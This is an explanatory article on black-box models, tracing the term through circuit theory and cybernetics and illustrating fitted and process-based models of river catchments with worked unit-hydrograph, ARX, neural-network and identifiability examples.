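# Black-Box Models: Fitted Input-Output Models and Process-Based Models Too Complex to Follow

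## What "black box" means and where the term came from

A black box is a system or model described only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Electrical engineers were among the first to work this way, with circuits whose behaviour they knew only at the terminals. During and after the Second World War, the term spread from electronics to cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), and from there to psychology, philosophy and environmental modelling. People now apply it to devices, statistical formulas, large computer simulations and neural networks. Some mean that nobody knows what is inside, others that the inside does not matter for the job at hand, and others that it is open to view but too complicated to follow. Publishing a model's code reveals its workings but does not make them easier to follow.

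### A river catchment as a model

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river, called the outlet. Some of the rain that falls on it evaporates, and the rest reaches the river by many routes, over the surface within hours or through soil and rock over months. A model of the catchment is a set of equations or rules that computes the flow at the outlet (the output) from a rainfall record (the input).

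About the simplest such model treats the whole catchment as one leaking bucket. Let S be the water in the bucket on a given day, Q the flow out of it and P the rain, all in millimetres of depth spread over the catchment. Leaving evaporation aside, the model has two equations:

Q(today) = k × S(today)

S(tomorrow) = S(today) − Q(today) + P(tomorrow)

Suppose k is 0.1, 40 mm of water remains from earlier weeks and 10 mm of rain falls. The bucket then holds 50 mm and releases 5 mm that day, or about 5.8 cubic metres a second from a catchment of 100 square kilometres. If the next two days are dry, it releases 4.5 mm and then 4.05 mm.

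Those two dry days have the same input but different outputs because the model carries stored water, S, over from one day to the next. S is the model's internal state. A hidden state makes a system hard to predict from its inputs and outputs alone. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu, in a chapter of *Frictions*, edited by Gómez-Venegas (2023), describe two imaginary machines that the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster used to illustrate this difficulty. His "trivial machine" pairs each input with one fixed output, so an observer can record the pairs in a table and use it to predict the machine. His "non-trivial machine" has a hidden state that changes with every input, so such a table soon fails. A catchment resembles the non-trivial machine, since 10 mm of rain may hardly raise the river when the soil is parched but can raise it sharply when the soil is sodden.

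The number k is a parameter, meaning that it stays fixed during a run while the state changes. k can't be measured directly because the bucket is not an object in the landscape. The modeller has to calibrate it, which means choosing a value that makes the computed flow match the flow at the gauge. Each rainless day multiplies the computed flow by 1 − k, so if the gauge shows a fall from 5 mm to 4.25 mm over one such day, a k of 0.15 reproduces it. Real rivers rarely fall at a constant rate, so a k that suits one week will be somewhat wrong for another, and the modeller has to compromise.

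### Three senses of the term

Sometimes the inside of a system is unknown. In limestone country, water sinks into unmapped fissures, and a hydrologist may have little more than rainfall and flow records. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, describes a wartime example. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it, up to 20 seconds after firing. He had no access to the pilot, so his device took the radar track of the previous tens of seconds, characterised it statistically and projected it forward. The calculation was the same whether a rocking motion came from the pilot's habits, a fault in the aircraft or gusts of wind. The predictions impressed the officials who saw them but held for only a couple of seconds, and data from one pilot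 were of little use for predicting another.

Sometimes people treat a system as a black box even though they know how it works inside or could find out. A flood forecaster who needs the flow at a town bridge may represent an upstream dam by a rule that links inflow to release, even when drawings of its spillways are readily available. A software tester does much the same when checking a program's outputs without reading its source code. Choosing to ignore the inside in this way is usually called black-boxing. The sociologist Bruno Latour used the word rather differently, to describe how people stop noticing the inner workings of machinery when it runs successfully.

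In the remaining sense, a model is a black box because nobody can follow it, even though everything inside is on record. One person can trace every step of the bucket model on a sheet of paper. A simulation that divides the catchment into thousands of patches, each with separate equations for soil, plants, snow and channels, may be just as open to inspection. Yet a hydrologist who changes one soil parameter may be unable to say why the flood peak moved. Similarly, anyone with a neural network's file can print out its numerical weights but still not be able to follow how the network produces its output. More access does not help in these cases, although it would with the fissures or the dam.

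Whether something is a black box depends on who is looking at it. The dam, for example, is not a black box to its operator. A single object can also be opaque in more than one way, as when a company keeps a simulation's code secret and its own staff cannot follow it either.

### White, grey and black models

Modellers also place their models on a scale from white to black, according to where the structure of the model comes from.

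| Position | Source of the structure | Example for a catchment | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Equations for known processes | Equations for water moving through soil, over land and down channels | Field measurements supply them, at least in principle |
| Grey box | Partly known processes, partly fitting | The leaking bucket | A few, mostly from calibration |
| Black box | Fitting alone | A formula that predicts tomorrow's flow from recent rain and flow | All from calibration |

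The bucket model is grey because its second equation is a physical water balance, but its first is based on a convenient guess that outflow is proportional to storage. Process-based models, in which each equation represents a process in the catchment, are towards the white end. Input-output models, which modellers fit to records without making any claim about the processes linking input to output, are at the black end.

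No model of a real river is a perfect white box. The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby pointed out that even a bicycle is a black box at the level of the forces between its atoms. Some writers call Newton's theory of gravitation a black-box theory because it relates masses and distances to a force without explaining what produces it. Any model in which water runs downhill relies on this theory. In practice, "white-box" means that the modeller has described the processes in as much detail as seems necessary to answer the question.

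The scale does not measure how well anyone understands the model. A regression with two coefficients counts as black even though a schoolchild can follow its arithmetic, which teaches nothing about soil. The thousand-patch simulation counts as white, but even its builders may be unable to follow it. Calling a model a "black box" can therefore be a complaint that it is purely fitted or that it is too complex to follow, and either can be true without the other.

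### The idea before the word

Circuit engineers had the idea well before they had the name. Their standard object was the two-port, a circuit with two pairs of terminals, such as a stretch of telephone line or an amplifier. If the circuit is linear (doubling what goes in doubles what comes out), then at any one frequency two equations hold all that an outside circuit can detect of it:

V₁ = z₁₁I₁ + z₁₂I₂

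V₂ = z₂₁I₁ + z₂₂I₂

V₁ and I₁ are the voltage and current at the input pair, and V₂ and I₂ are those at the output pair. The four z values are impedances, which an engineer can measure at the terminals without opening the case. Belevitch (1962), in a history of circuit theory, credits the German engineer Franz Breisig with treating two-ports in 1921 purely through such equations.

Engineers usually began with a circuit and worked out its behaviour. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, the German mathematician Wilhelm Cauer instead began with a behaviour, an impedance prescribed for every frequency, and looked for circuits of resistors, coils and capacitors that would produce it. *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000) describes the programme that grew from this work and that he restated in his 1941 textbook. Its aim was to determine which behaviours real components can produce,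 which circuits are equivalent because they have the same behaviour, and how closely a possible behaviour can approximate the one the designer wants.

Cauer found families of equivalent circuits. A linear transformation of the internal currents and charges turns one member of a family into another without changing the impedance at the terminals. A filter designer can therefore choose the cheapest member, but someone with a closed circuit cannot tell from that impedance which member is inside. In 2000, Cauer and colleagues described the 1926 thesis using the word "black-box", a term the thesis itself did not use.

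### Boxes that were black

The entry *black box* (2020) on the website Wordorigins collects examples of journalists using the term for equipment in black housings. A 1932 magazine article described the "little black box" with typewriter-like keys that an operator on a destroyer used to steer the crewless target ship USS *Utah*. The term referred to a wheeled chamber for scoring practice bombing runs in 1936, a police radio transmitter in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1937, and the computing gunsight in the turrets of the B-17 bomber in 1943. In these examples, the term describes an object's colour and has nothing to do with modelling. The gunsight comes closest to the later meaning because its users relied on a mechanism they did not understand.

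It is uncertain how "black box" went from naming an object to naming a way of modelling. Galison, in the 2003 interview, traces the term to wartime radar work, where it meant that a circuit in the box behaved in a certain way and the user didn't need to know its layout. At MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the amplifiers, receivers and filters did sit in black-speckled enclosures. *Black Boxes* (Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle, 2020) gives two other accounts. In one, from Philipp von Hilgers, the original black box was the sealed case in which the physicist Edward Bowen carried a magnetron, the key component of a new kind of radar, from Britain to the United States in 1940. In the other, the term is a pun on the name of Harold S. Black of Bell Laboratories, who devised a feedback circuit for amplifiers (in 1934, according to Geitz and colleagues) that was "Black's box". Geitz and colleagues find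 this second story less adventurous and more plausible, and leave open whether the object or the concept came first.

The article about the *Utah* predates both Bowen's journey and 1934, which is evidence against either episode as the origin of the phrase itself. Either could still have helped give the phrase its new meaning, but neither story comes with a document in which someone makes that connection. The idea was in circulation by June 1942, when Wiener described in a letter how communication engineers specify what an instrument between four terminals must do before anyone considers what the box contains. He wrote "box" without "black". The full term seems to have entered English in its new sense around 1945.

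The Wordorigins entry traces the use of "black box" for flight recorders to an older habit of calling any housed electronic device a black box. It quotes a New York newspaper of January 1961 that calls the recorder from a crashed airliner a "little black box". Manufacturers paint flight recorders orange so that searchers can find them.

### The transistor as a black box

The modelling sense was in print by July 1949. In *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, written for engineers who wanted to build circuits with the new device, Ryder and Kircher (1949) remarked that any "black box" with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act the same way. The term is in quotation marks there but not three pages later, which suggests that it was still slightly informal.

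Physicists at Bell understood the transistor reasonably well by then, but calculating its performance from the physics required many numbers that were hard to obtain. Ryder and Kircher set aside its internal physics and measured it as a two-port. They sent a small alternating current of a few thousand cycles a second into one pair of terminals and read the voltage with a meter that drew almost no current. For the early "Type A" transistor, the average results were 530 ohms for z₁₁, 290 for z₁₂, 34,000 for z₂₁ and 19,000 for z₂₂. With these four numbers and the equations above, a designer could work out an amplifier's gain and whether it would break into unwanted oscillation.

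Ryder and Kircher acknowledged that the four numbers hold only for small signals around one operating point. In switches and oscillators, where the signals swing widely, the linear description is only a rough guide or fails altogether. Individual transistors also varied a good deal. Many different equivalent circuits reproduce the same terminal behaviour, but the most convenient one turned out to be closest to the physical arrangement inside the device. Ryder and Kircher joked that the physical details had "sneaked in the back door", and continued to ignore them.

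### From electronics to a general theory

Galison observes that the American radar programme alone cost two billion dollars, and that thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war used to thinking in terms of black boxes and feedback. As early as November 1944, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring approached Wiener about reducing mental functions to circuits, and gave him a list of 14 functions to start with. In an earlier article, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) argues that the anti-aircraft predictor, with its feedback and black boxes, became Wiener's model for understanding the universe itself.

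Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, describes how cyberneticians in the 1950s and 1960s took the concept from electronic engineers and used it both as a metaphor and as a physical or mathematical model. On 20 January 1951, Ashby hosted a small meeting with Wiener at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Ashby's journal records that Wiener spoke of "the problem of the black box", which is to feed signals into a box with unknown contents, observe what comes out and deduce a machine that would perform equally well. This is close to Cauer's design problem, except that the target behaviour now comes from an existing object, such as a brain.

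Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the black box, considering what an experimenter can infer about a sealed device from its switches and dials. He also applied the term more broadly, writing that a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the latch is dealing with a black box, and so ultimately is everyone who deals with any real object. Used this broadly, the term doesn't distinguish one model from another, and working modellers have mostly kept to narrower uses.

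Geitz and colleagues note that the term "black box" appears in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, only in the introduction to the second edition, of 1961. There he contrasted it with the "white box", something built to a known plan that fixes in advance how output will depend on input. The white end of the modellers' scale thus originally described things people build. Applying the term to rivers, which nobody built to a plan, means trusting the model's equations to describe how output depends on input, as a plan would.

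The Argentine philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes in 1963. He used the term for a way of studying a system that treats its constitution and structure as "altogether irrelevant". The theory names no particular variables or laws and requires little more than that inputs come before the outputs they produce, so it can apply to a circuit, an economy or a catchment. Bunge distinguished three problems. For a catchment, prediction means finding the flow from the catchment's properties and the rain. Inverse prediction means finding the rain from the properties and the flow. What he called the explanation problem means finding a kind of catchment that could connect the rain and the flow. Prediction usually has a definite answer, while the other two problems may have many.

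### The label in hydrology and ecology

Historians of the term have mostly followed engineers and cyberneticians, and it is harder to establish when hydrologists and ecologists adopted it. It may have reached them through circuit theory. The ecologist H. T. Odum and his team built electric-circuit models of ecological systems, which Gómez-Venegas lists among the offshoots of cybernetics, but this doesn't show that they took the term from engineers as well. In both fields "black box" became a common label for an empirical model, which is fitted to records of inputs and outputs without representing the processes that connect them, in contrast to a mechanistic or process-based model. This meaning is narrower than any in Ashby or Bunge. It describes how the modeller built the model, so a hydrologist may use the term even for a model of a river whose soils and rocks are thoroughly mapped.

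## Building a model from inputs and outputs alone

Engineers call building models from records of inputs and outputs "system identification", a name that dates from the late 1950s. Hydrologists were doing much of this with pencil and paper by 1932. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) lists five steps: collect data, choose a class of models, choose a structure within that class, estimate the parameters and validate the result. In the black-box version, the records are the only source of information, so a modeller cannot expect the model to reproduce anything that left no trace in them.

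### Sherman's unit hydrograph

A hydrograph is a plot of a river's flow against time. *The relation of hydrographs of runoff to size and character of drainage‐basins* (Sherman, 1932) defined a "unit graph", which hydrologists now call the unit hydrograph. It is the hydrograph that results when one inch of runoff enters the river system in one day, or in another convenient unit of time. An engineer derives it from past records and can then compute the flow from any later storm by adding scaled and delayed copies of it.

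The input is effective rain, the rain left after losses to soil, plants and evaporation. The output is direct runoff, the river's flow minus the slow groundwater seepage that would have kept it running without the rain. No instrument records either quantity, so both must be estimated before the model is built. *Synthesis of Literature, Loss-Rate Functions, Regional Characteristics of Unit Hydrographs* (Thompson, 2005) describes the traditional procedure, in which the engineer subtracts a constant rate of loss from the rain and an estimate of the seepage from the flow.

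Suppose that a catchment takes three days to pass on a day's effective rain, with 20% leaving on the day it falls, 50% the next day and 30% the day after. If P is effective rain and Q is direct runoff, both in millimetres, the model is a weighted sum:

Q(t) = u₁P(t) + u₂P(t − 1) + u₃P(t − 2)

Here t is the day, and the weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With 10 mm of effective rain on the first day and 20 mm on the second, the sum is as follows.

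| Day | Effective rain (mm) | Flow from day 1's rain | Flow from day 2's rain | Total flow (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The weights add up to 1, so all 30 mm of effective rain eventually passes the gauge.

### Recovering the weights from the records

In practice the engineer has the rain and the flows and wants the weights. On day 1 only the first weight matters, so 2 = 10u₁ and u₁ is 0.2. On day 2, 9 = 10u₂ + 20 × 0.2, so u₂ is 0.5. On day 3, 13 = 10u₃ + 20 × 0.5, so u₃ is 0.3. Day 4 provides a check, because 20 × 0.3 is 6, which matches that day's flow.

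Real measurements contain errors, and this method magnifies them. If the gauge had read 2.5 mm on day 1 instead of 2, the same steps would give weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and predict 10 mm on day 4 instead of 6. The errors grow if the response is allowed to last longer. Each is twice the last with the opposite sign, so a fourth weight would be −0.4 and a fifth 0.8. A negative weight would mean that rain removes water from the river. Thompson reports that estimates from real storms often show negative values and oscillations.

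The usual remedy is least squares, which uses all the equations together and finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. With the faulty reading of 2.5 mm, least squares on the four days gives weights of about 0.21, 0.49 and 0.30, very close to the true ones. According to Thompson, Snyder applied the method in 1956 to ten storms from two catchments, and later work showed that fitting several storms together reduces the oscillations. In 1992, Bruen and Dooge used ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. They got smoother and more plausible hydrographs, but a slightly worse fit to the recorded flows.

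### Linearity and an unchanging response

The unit hydrograph depends on two assumptions. The first is linearity, which means that doubling the effective rain doubles the flow on every day, and the flows from separate storms add together. The second is that the response does not change over time, so a millimetre of effective rain produces the same sequence of flows whenever it falls.

Neither assumption is quite true. Deep water runs down a channel faster than shallow water, so a large flood tends to arrive sooner and peak higher than a scaled-up small one would. *Unit Hydrograph*, a guide from the US Association of State Dam Safety Officials, quotes a finding that field and laboratory tests contradict strict linearity. Thompson considers the assumptions especially weak for small catchments, but good enough for most engineering design. Sherman recommended the method for catchments of less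 than about 2,000 square miles (5,200 square kilometres). The method also assumes that effective rain falls evenly over the whole catchment.

The calculation of effective rain hides some of the nonlinearity, because the engineer accounts for soil wetness in that step, before applying the weights. A unit hydrograph can therefore work well for past storms, where the engineer can calculate the losses from the recorded flow, but less well for forecasts, where the engineer has to guess them.

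### Adding past flows

A unit hydrograph needs a weight for every day on which old rain still affects the river. The leaking bucket with k = 0.1 has weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on without end, and after 20 days it has released only 88% of a day's rain. But yesterday's flow already reflects all the earlier rain. Combining the bucket's two equations eliminates the storage and leaves

Q(t) = 0.9Q(t − 1) + 0.1P(t)

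Two numbers now replace an endless list of weights. This is a simple case of the ARX model, short for "autoregressive with exogenous input", in which the output depends on its own past values and on an outside input. For a river, the general form is

Q(t) = a₁Q(t − 1) + … + aₙQ(t − n) + b₁P(t) + … + bₘP(t − m + 1) + e(t)

The a's and b's are parameters, n and m are the orders of the two parts, and e(t) is what the other terms leave unexplained. If n is zero, engineers call the result a finite impulse response model (Taragna, lecture slides). The unit hydrograph has this form.

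With error-free data from the bucket, two days would be enough to find both parameters. On a dry day the flow falls from 5 to 4.5 mm, so a₁ is 0.9. If 20 mm of rain then raises the flow from 4.05 to 5.645 mm, the extra 2 mm over 0.9 × 4.05 makes b₁ equal to 0.1. A real record forces a compromise, as it did with k, and the modeller again turns to least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise

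V = (1/N) × the sum over all N days of (observed flow − predicted flow)²

The prediction is a weighted sum of known quantities, so a computer can find the best parameters by solving one set of linear equations. The basic techniques are much older than their use in engineering, and *Four Encounters with System Identification* traces them back to Gauss.

### Choosing the order

Adding more past days to an ARX model can't make the fit worse, because the computer can always set the new parameters to zero. With as many parameters as observations, the fit usually becomes perfect. By then the model is overfitting, which means it reproduces gauge errors and other accidents of the record that will not recur.

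*Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how the number of parameters affects a model's error. Suppose the model family contains the true system, the noise has variance σ², and the N observations far outnumber the p parameters. The average squared error is then about σ²(1 + p/N) on new data and about σ²(1 − p/N) on the data used for fitting. With 200 days of data and 4 parameters, these errors are 1.02σ² and 0.98σ². Adding 36 useless parameters lowers the error on the fitted days to 0.80σ² but raises the error on new days to 1.20σ².

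A model with too few parameters also predicts poorly, because it misses real features of the river. As the order increases, the error on new data typically falls to a minimum and then rises. Some modellers look for the minimum with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for extra parameters to the measure of fit. Others hold back part of the record, fit models of several orders to the rest and choose the one with the smallest error on the held-back part.

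A modeller can also examine a fitted model's errors day by day. If the model is adequate, the errors should show no pattern and no relation to the input. A model that predicts too low after every heavy storm is missing something, even if its average error is small.

### Scoring the model on data held back

A fair test of the model uses a part of the record that had no role in fitting it or choosing its order. For rivers, it is better to hold back whole years than scattered days, because the flow on a single missing day is easy to guess from the days before and after.

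Hydrologists often score the result with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which Nash and Sutcliffe introduced in 1970:

NSE = 1 − [sum of (observed − simulated)²] / [sum of (observed − observed mean)²]

Suppose the observed flows are 2, 9, 13 and 6 mm, as in the table, and a model gives 4, 8, 11 and 7. The squared errors add up to 10. The mean observed flow is 7.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 65, so the NSE is 1 − 10/65, or about 0.85. A perfect match would score 1, a model that gave 7.5 every day would score 0, and a worse model would have a negative score.

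The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) squares the errors, which makes a few large floods count for more than months of low flow, so a model can score well and still be of little use in a drought. Pechlivanidis, Jackson and colleagues (2011), in *Catchment Scale Hydrological Modelling*, also cite studies in which models calibrated with the NSE captured the timing of peaks but underestimated the average and variability of the flow.

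The NSE also depends on whether the model had access to measured flows during the test, so a score from one-day predictions is not comparable with one from a simulation. In a one-day prediction, an ARX model starts from yesterday's gauge reading. In a simulation, it receives only the rain and uses its own earlier outputs in place of the readings, so its errors can build up. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, warn that a good prediction model may fail completely as a simulation. On a large, slow river, the rule that tomorrow's flow will equal today's can get a high NSE without using the rain at all. A model with a₁ equal to 1.02 might also predict tomorrow's flow tolerably well, but in a simulation it would multiply an initial error more than a thousandfold within a year.

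### Neural networks

Many systems are too nonlinear for a weighted sum to describe. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of a fighter aircraft's wing, which engineers tested by shaking its tip. When they shook the tip harder, the wing's resonance frequency and damping changed because of friction and gaps in the bolted joint between the wing and a missile. A linear model fitted to gentle shaking would incorrectly predict the wing's response to violent shaking, much as the four-number description of the transistor was reliable only for small signals.

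A neural network keeps the ARX model's list of past inputs and outputs but replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. In a network with one hidden layer, each "neuron" in that layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results plus another constant. In symbols,

predicted flow = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

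where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the constants, and φ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for φ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron might then compute

max(0, P(t) + 0.5P(t − 1) − 20)

This neuron outputs 0 if 10 mm of rain fell both yesterday and today, but 5 if 10 mm fell yesterday and 20 mm today. It behaves rather like soil that sheds water only when wet enough. Many such neurons together can approximate a complicated relation between rain and flow. A deep network, in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, can often do so with fewer parameters.

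Training, which is another term for calibration, sets the 20 mm threshold along with all the other weights, so the modeller does not choose it. A computer starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on the record, measures the error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Unlike in the linear case, the search may end at a set of weights that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Modellers often watch the error on a held-back validation set during training and stop when it begins to rise.

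A linear ARX model with 15 past flows and 15 past rainfalls as inputs has 30 parameters, while a network with the same inputs and 10 neurons in one hidden layer has 321. Many networks have more parameters than there are observations, and the formula for overfitting does not cover that case. Pillonetto and colleagues review evidence that some of these networks fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well. In such cases the error on new data can fall a second time as the network grows, which researchers call double descent. The formula therefore gives no reason to reject a large network, though a near-perfect fit to the training data does not show that the network will predict new data well.

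Someone still has to choose the number of neurons and past days, and the test data can easily influence that choice. *NARX Identification using Derivative-Based Regularized Neural Networks* (2022) used 10 neurons and 15 past inputs and outputs, chosen by comparing alternatives on the test set. The paper acknowledges that this "abused" the test set and might have favoured the classical method in the comparison. It is safest to divide the record into one part for training, another for choosing among designs and a third that nobody uses until the end.

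### Networks with a memory

A network whose input covers a fixed number of past days cannot use data from before then. In a snowy catchment, water that fell in December may not reach the river until May. The modeller could extend the input by five months, or could use a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers from one day to the next and updates them with each new input, as the bucket model does with its storage S.

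Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Adjusting the weights requires calculating how a small change in December would have affected the flow in May, and that effect is multiplied by a factor for each day in between. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the effect remains after 100 days. If it is greater than 1, the effect can instead grow exponentially.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network designed to avoid this problem. It has many memory cells, each holding one number, c, which it updates by the rule

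c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g

Here g is the new information, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. A third gate controls how much the memory affects the output. The network recomputes the gates each day from the weather and its own recent results, using weights set in training. The bucket always keeps 90% of its water from one day to the next, whereas an LSTM cell could keep 99% of its value during a frost and 70% during a thaw. If temperature is among the inputs and the flow record shows the spring melt, training may produce cells that behave this way, even though nobody labels a cell "snow" or programs snow into the network.

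Pillonetto and colleagues note that a long memory is not always useful in engineering, because the effects of an input on many machines fade quickly. It is more likely to help in catchments with snow or deep groundwater. LSTMs now rival process-based models on many rivers, in tests described later.

### Where these models work and where they fail

Fitted models are relatively cheap to build and fast to run. Schoukens and Ljung observe that industry prefers physical models but often cannot afford them, since a detailed one may have thousands of equations and be too slow for real-time control. A flood forecaster with a long record and a few hours' warning may not need to know which hillside the water came from. Singh, Mishra and Jain (2014), in *A review of the synthetic unit hydrograph*, write that the unit hydrograph is still among the most widely used methods for flood warning on gauged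 rivers, more than 75 years after Sherman introduced it.

All of these models are limited by the data used to fit them. A few points are enough to fit a linear model's flat surface, which the model extends indefinitely, whether or not the real system stays linear. A nonlinear model's surface is curved, and Schoukens and Ljung warn that its shape outside the range of the data can't be inferred from the data. They advise against extrapolating unless physical knowledge supplies the shape. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about nonlinear ARX models, whose training inputs must span the whole range of intended use. Hydrologists have to wait for the weather to produce those inputs, whereas an engineer testing a wing can shake it as hard as the tests require.

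If the largest storm on record brought 80 mm of effective rain, a unit hydrograph will predict exactly twice that storm's flow for 160 mm, even if the river would have overflowed its banks by then. An LSTM is likely to err differently. In a common design, its output is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, so once training has fixed the weights, the flow it predicts can't exceed a certain limit, however much it rains. Pechlivanidis and colleagues note that hydrologists have used empirical models for extreme floods anyway, usually without formal limits on the likely error.

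Moving a fitted model to another river is also extrapolation. Hydrologists have long estimated unit hydrographs for ungauged rivers from features such as catchment area and channel length. In 1938, Snyder found that the coefficient governing the height of the peak lay between 0.56 and 0.69 in American catchments. Singh and colleagues cite a value of 0.94 for the Ramganga catchment in the Himalayas. With catchment size and response time unchanged, using even the highest of Snyder's values for the Ramganga would underestimate the peak by about a quarter.

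A catchment can also change after the record ends. Suppose that a town spreads over the example catchment and the true weights become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Effective rain of 10 and then 20 mm now produces flows of 5, 14, 9 and 2 mm. The old model still predicts a peak of 13 mm on day 3, which is 1 mm too low and a day late. The paving would also increase the share of rain that becomes effective, which the weights do not cover. The modeller can refit the model once enough storms have passed over the new town, but that is too late to help a council decide whether to allow the building.

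A fitted model also cannot estimate quantities that nobody measured. A model fitted to rain and flow at one gauge has no output for soil moisture, groundwater depth or the flow at a bridge upstream. The values in an LSTM's memory cells may rise and fall with the snowpack, but checking this requires a snow record, and a network with quite different cell values might have matched the flows equally well.

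## What inputs and outputs cannot reveal about the inside

Even a complete and error-free record of inputs and outputs may not identify the mechanism that produced it, because two different mechanisms can give the same output for every possible input. No external test can then tell them apart. Short records and gauge errors make the problem worse.

### Ashby's procedure

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby described how to investigate a sealed box from its switches and dials. He wrote that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret bombsight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. At each step the experimenter writes down the positions of the switches and dials, and Ashby called this record a protocol. Someone who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one sequence of settings to another and may as well choose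 by throwing dice.

One of Ashby's boxes has two input settings, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. Its protocol runs for 17 steps, with one letter here for each step:

Inputs: αααααβββααβαββαβα

Outputs: gjffffhhhjfhjfhjf

The experimenter sorts the steps by which output came next. For example, input α coincides with output h three times, and the next output is j each time. Sorting all the steps this way gives a table of the next output.

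| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not seen | h | f |

No combination led to two different outputs, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine and predict its behavior from the table. The gap under g will stay empty, because the box started at g and no entry in the table leads back there. Ashby called such states inaccessible and compared them to the state of an enemy mine before it explodes, or of an animal before it learns. A hydrologist cannot start again with a second copy of the river, as a psychologist can with another untrained animal.

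If one combination had led to different outputs, the experimenter could have looked for a variable missing from the record. When that variable can't be observed, earlier inputs may substitute for it. Ashby described two observers of the same box, one of whom can see a part that the other cannot. The observer who sees the part predicts the box from its present state, while the other needs to know what happened earlier and concludes that the box has a memory. They don't disagree, because they are describing different sets of variables. The ARX model of the leaking bucket is like the second observer's description, since it uses yesterday's flow in place of water that nobody measured.

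### Machines that match from outside

Ashby argued that everything an experimenter can learn from a black box comes from rearranging the protocol, the record of its inputs and outputs. This identifies the machine only "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of one machine's states turns its transition table into the other's.

His example was a pair of boxes. In the first, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. In the second, a voltage drives current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. An electrician can choose the three components to match the wheel's inertia, the liquid's friction and the spring's stiffness. If both boxes then start from rest, any sequence of settings produces the same readings on both. If the middle of each box is covered, an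 observer could not work out which one contains the wheel, even with infinitely many tests.

Sometimes an experimenter cannot even find out which state a machine started in, despite having its full design. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates a theorem that the American mathematician Edward F. Moore published in 1956 about sequential machines, which move from one state to another as inputs arrive. Moore proved that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. The machine in this table has that property.

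| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in A. The output is 0, which rules out D. If the experimenter enters 0, the machine moves to D, but it would also have done so from C, so no later input can show which of the two it started in. If the experimenter enters 1 instead, the machine moves to C, as it would have done from B. Input 1 would have distinguished A from C, and input 0 would have distinguished A from B, but using either input makes the other test impossible. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which concerns the position and velocity of an electron. The machine's limit is easier to overcome, since two copies in the same starting state would allow both tests.

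Some machines have pairs of states that give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. A designer can merge such a pair without changing the machine's behaviour, so a box with 4 states and a box with 400 may behave alike. At best, an experimenter can find the smallest number of states that would account for the behaviour.

All this assumes unlimited testing. A finite test rules out fewer possibilities, because two machines could give the same outputs for the first thousand inputs and then differ. For example, until someone enters the right numbers, a box with a combination lock behaves just like a box that never opens.

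### Two reservoirs in either order

Suppose a river passes through two reservoirs, one after the other, and each obeys the leaking-bucket equations. One releases half its water each day, so water stays in it for an average of 2 days. The other releases a fifth, so water stays for an average of 5 days. If 100 mm of effective rain enters the upper reservoir on day 1, the two possible orders give these results, with all figures in millimetres and storage taken before each day's release.

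| Day | Upper, fast first | Lower, fast first | Upper, slow first | Lower, slow first | Outflow, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 26 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 | 64.5 | 64 | 25.8 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 57.85 | 51.2 | 23.14 | 11.57 |

The outflow agrees on every later day too. If k₁ and k₂ are the fractions that the reservoirs release each day, eliminating the two storages gives

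Q(t) = [(1 − k₁) + (1 − k₂)]Q(t − 1) − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)Q(t − 2) + k₁k₂P(t)

Swapping k₁ and k₂ does not change the equation, because they enter it only through a sum and two products. With the values 0.5 and 0.2 in either order, the equation is Q(t) = 1.3Q(t − 1) − 0.4Q(t − 2) + 0.1P(t).

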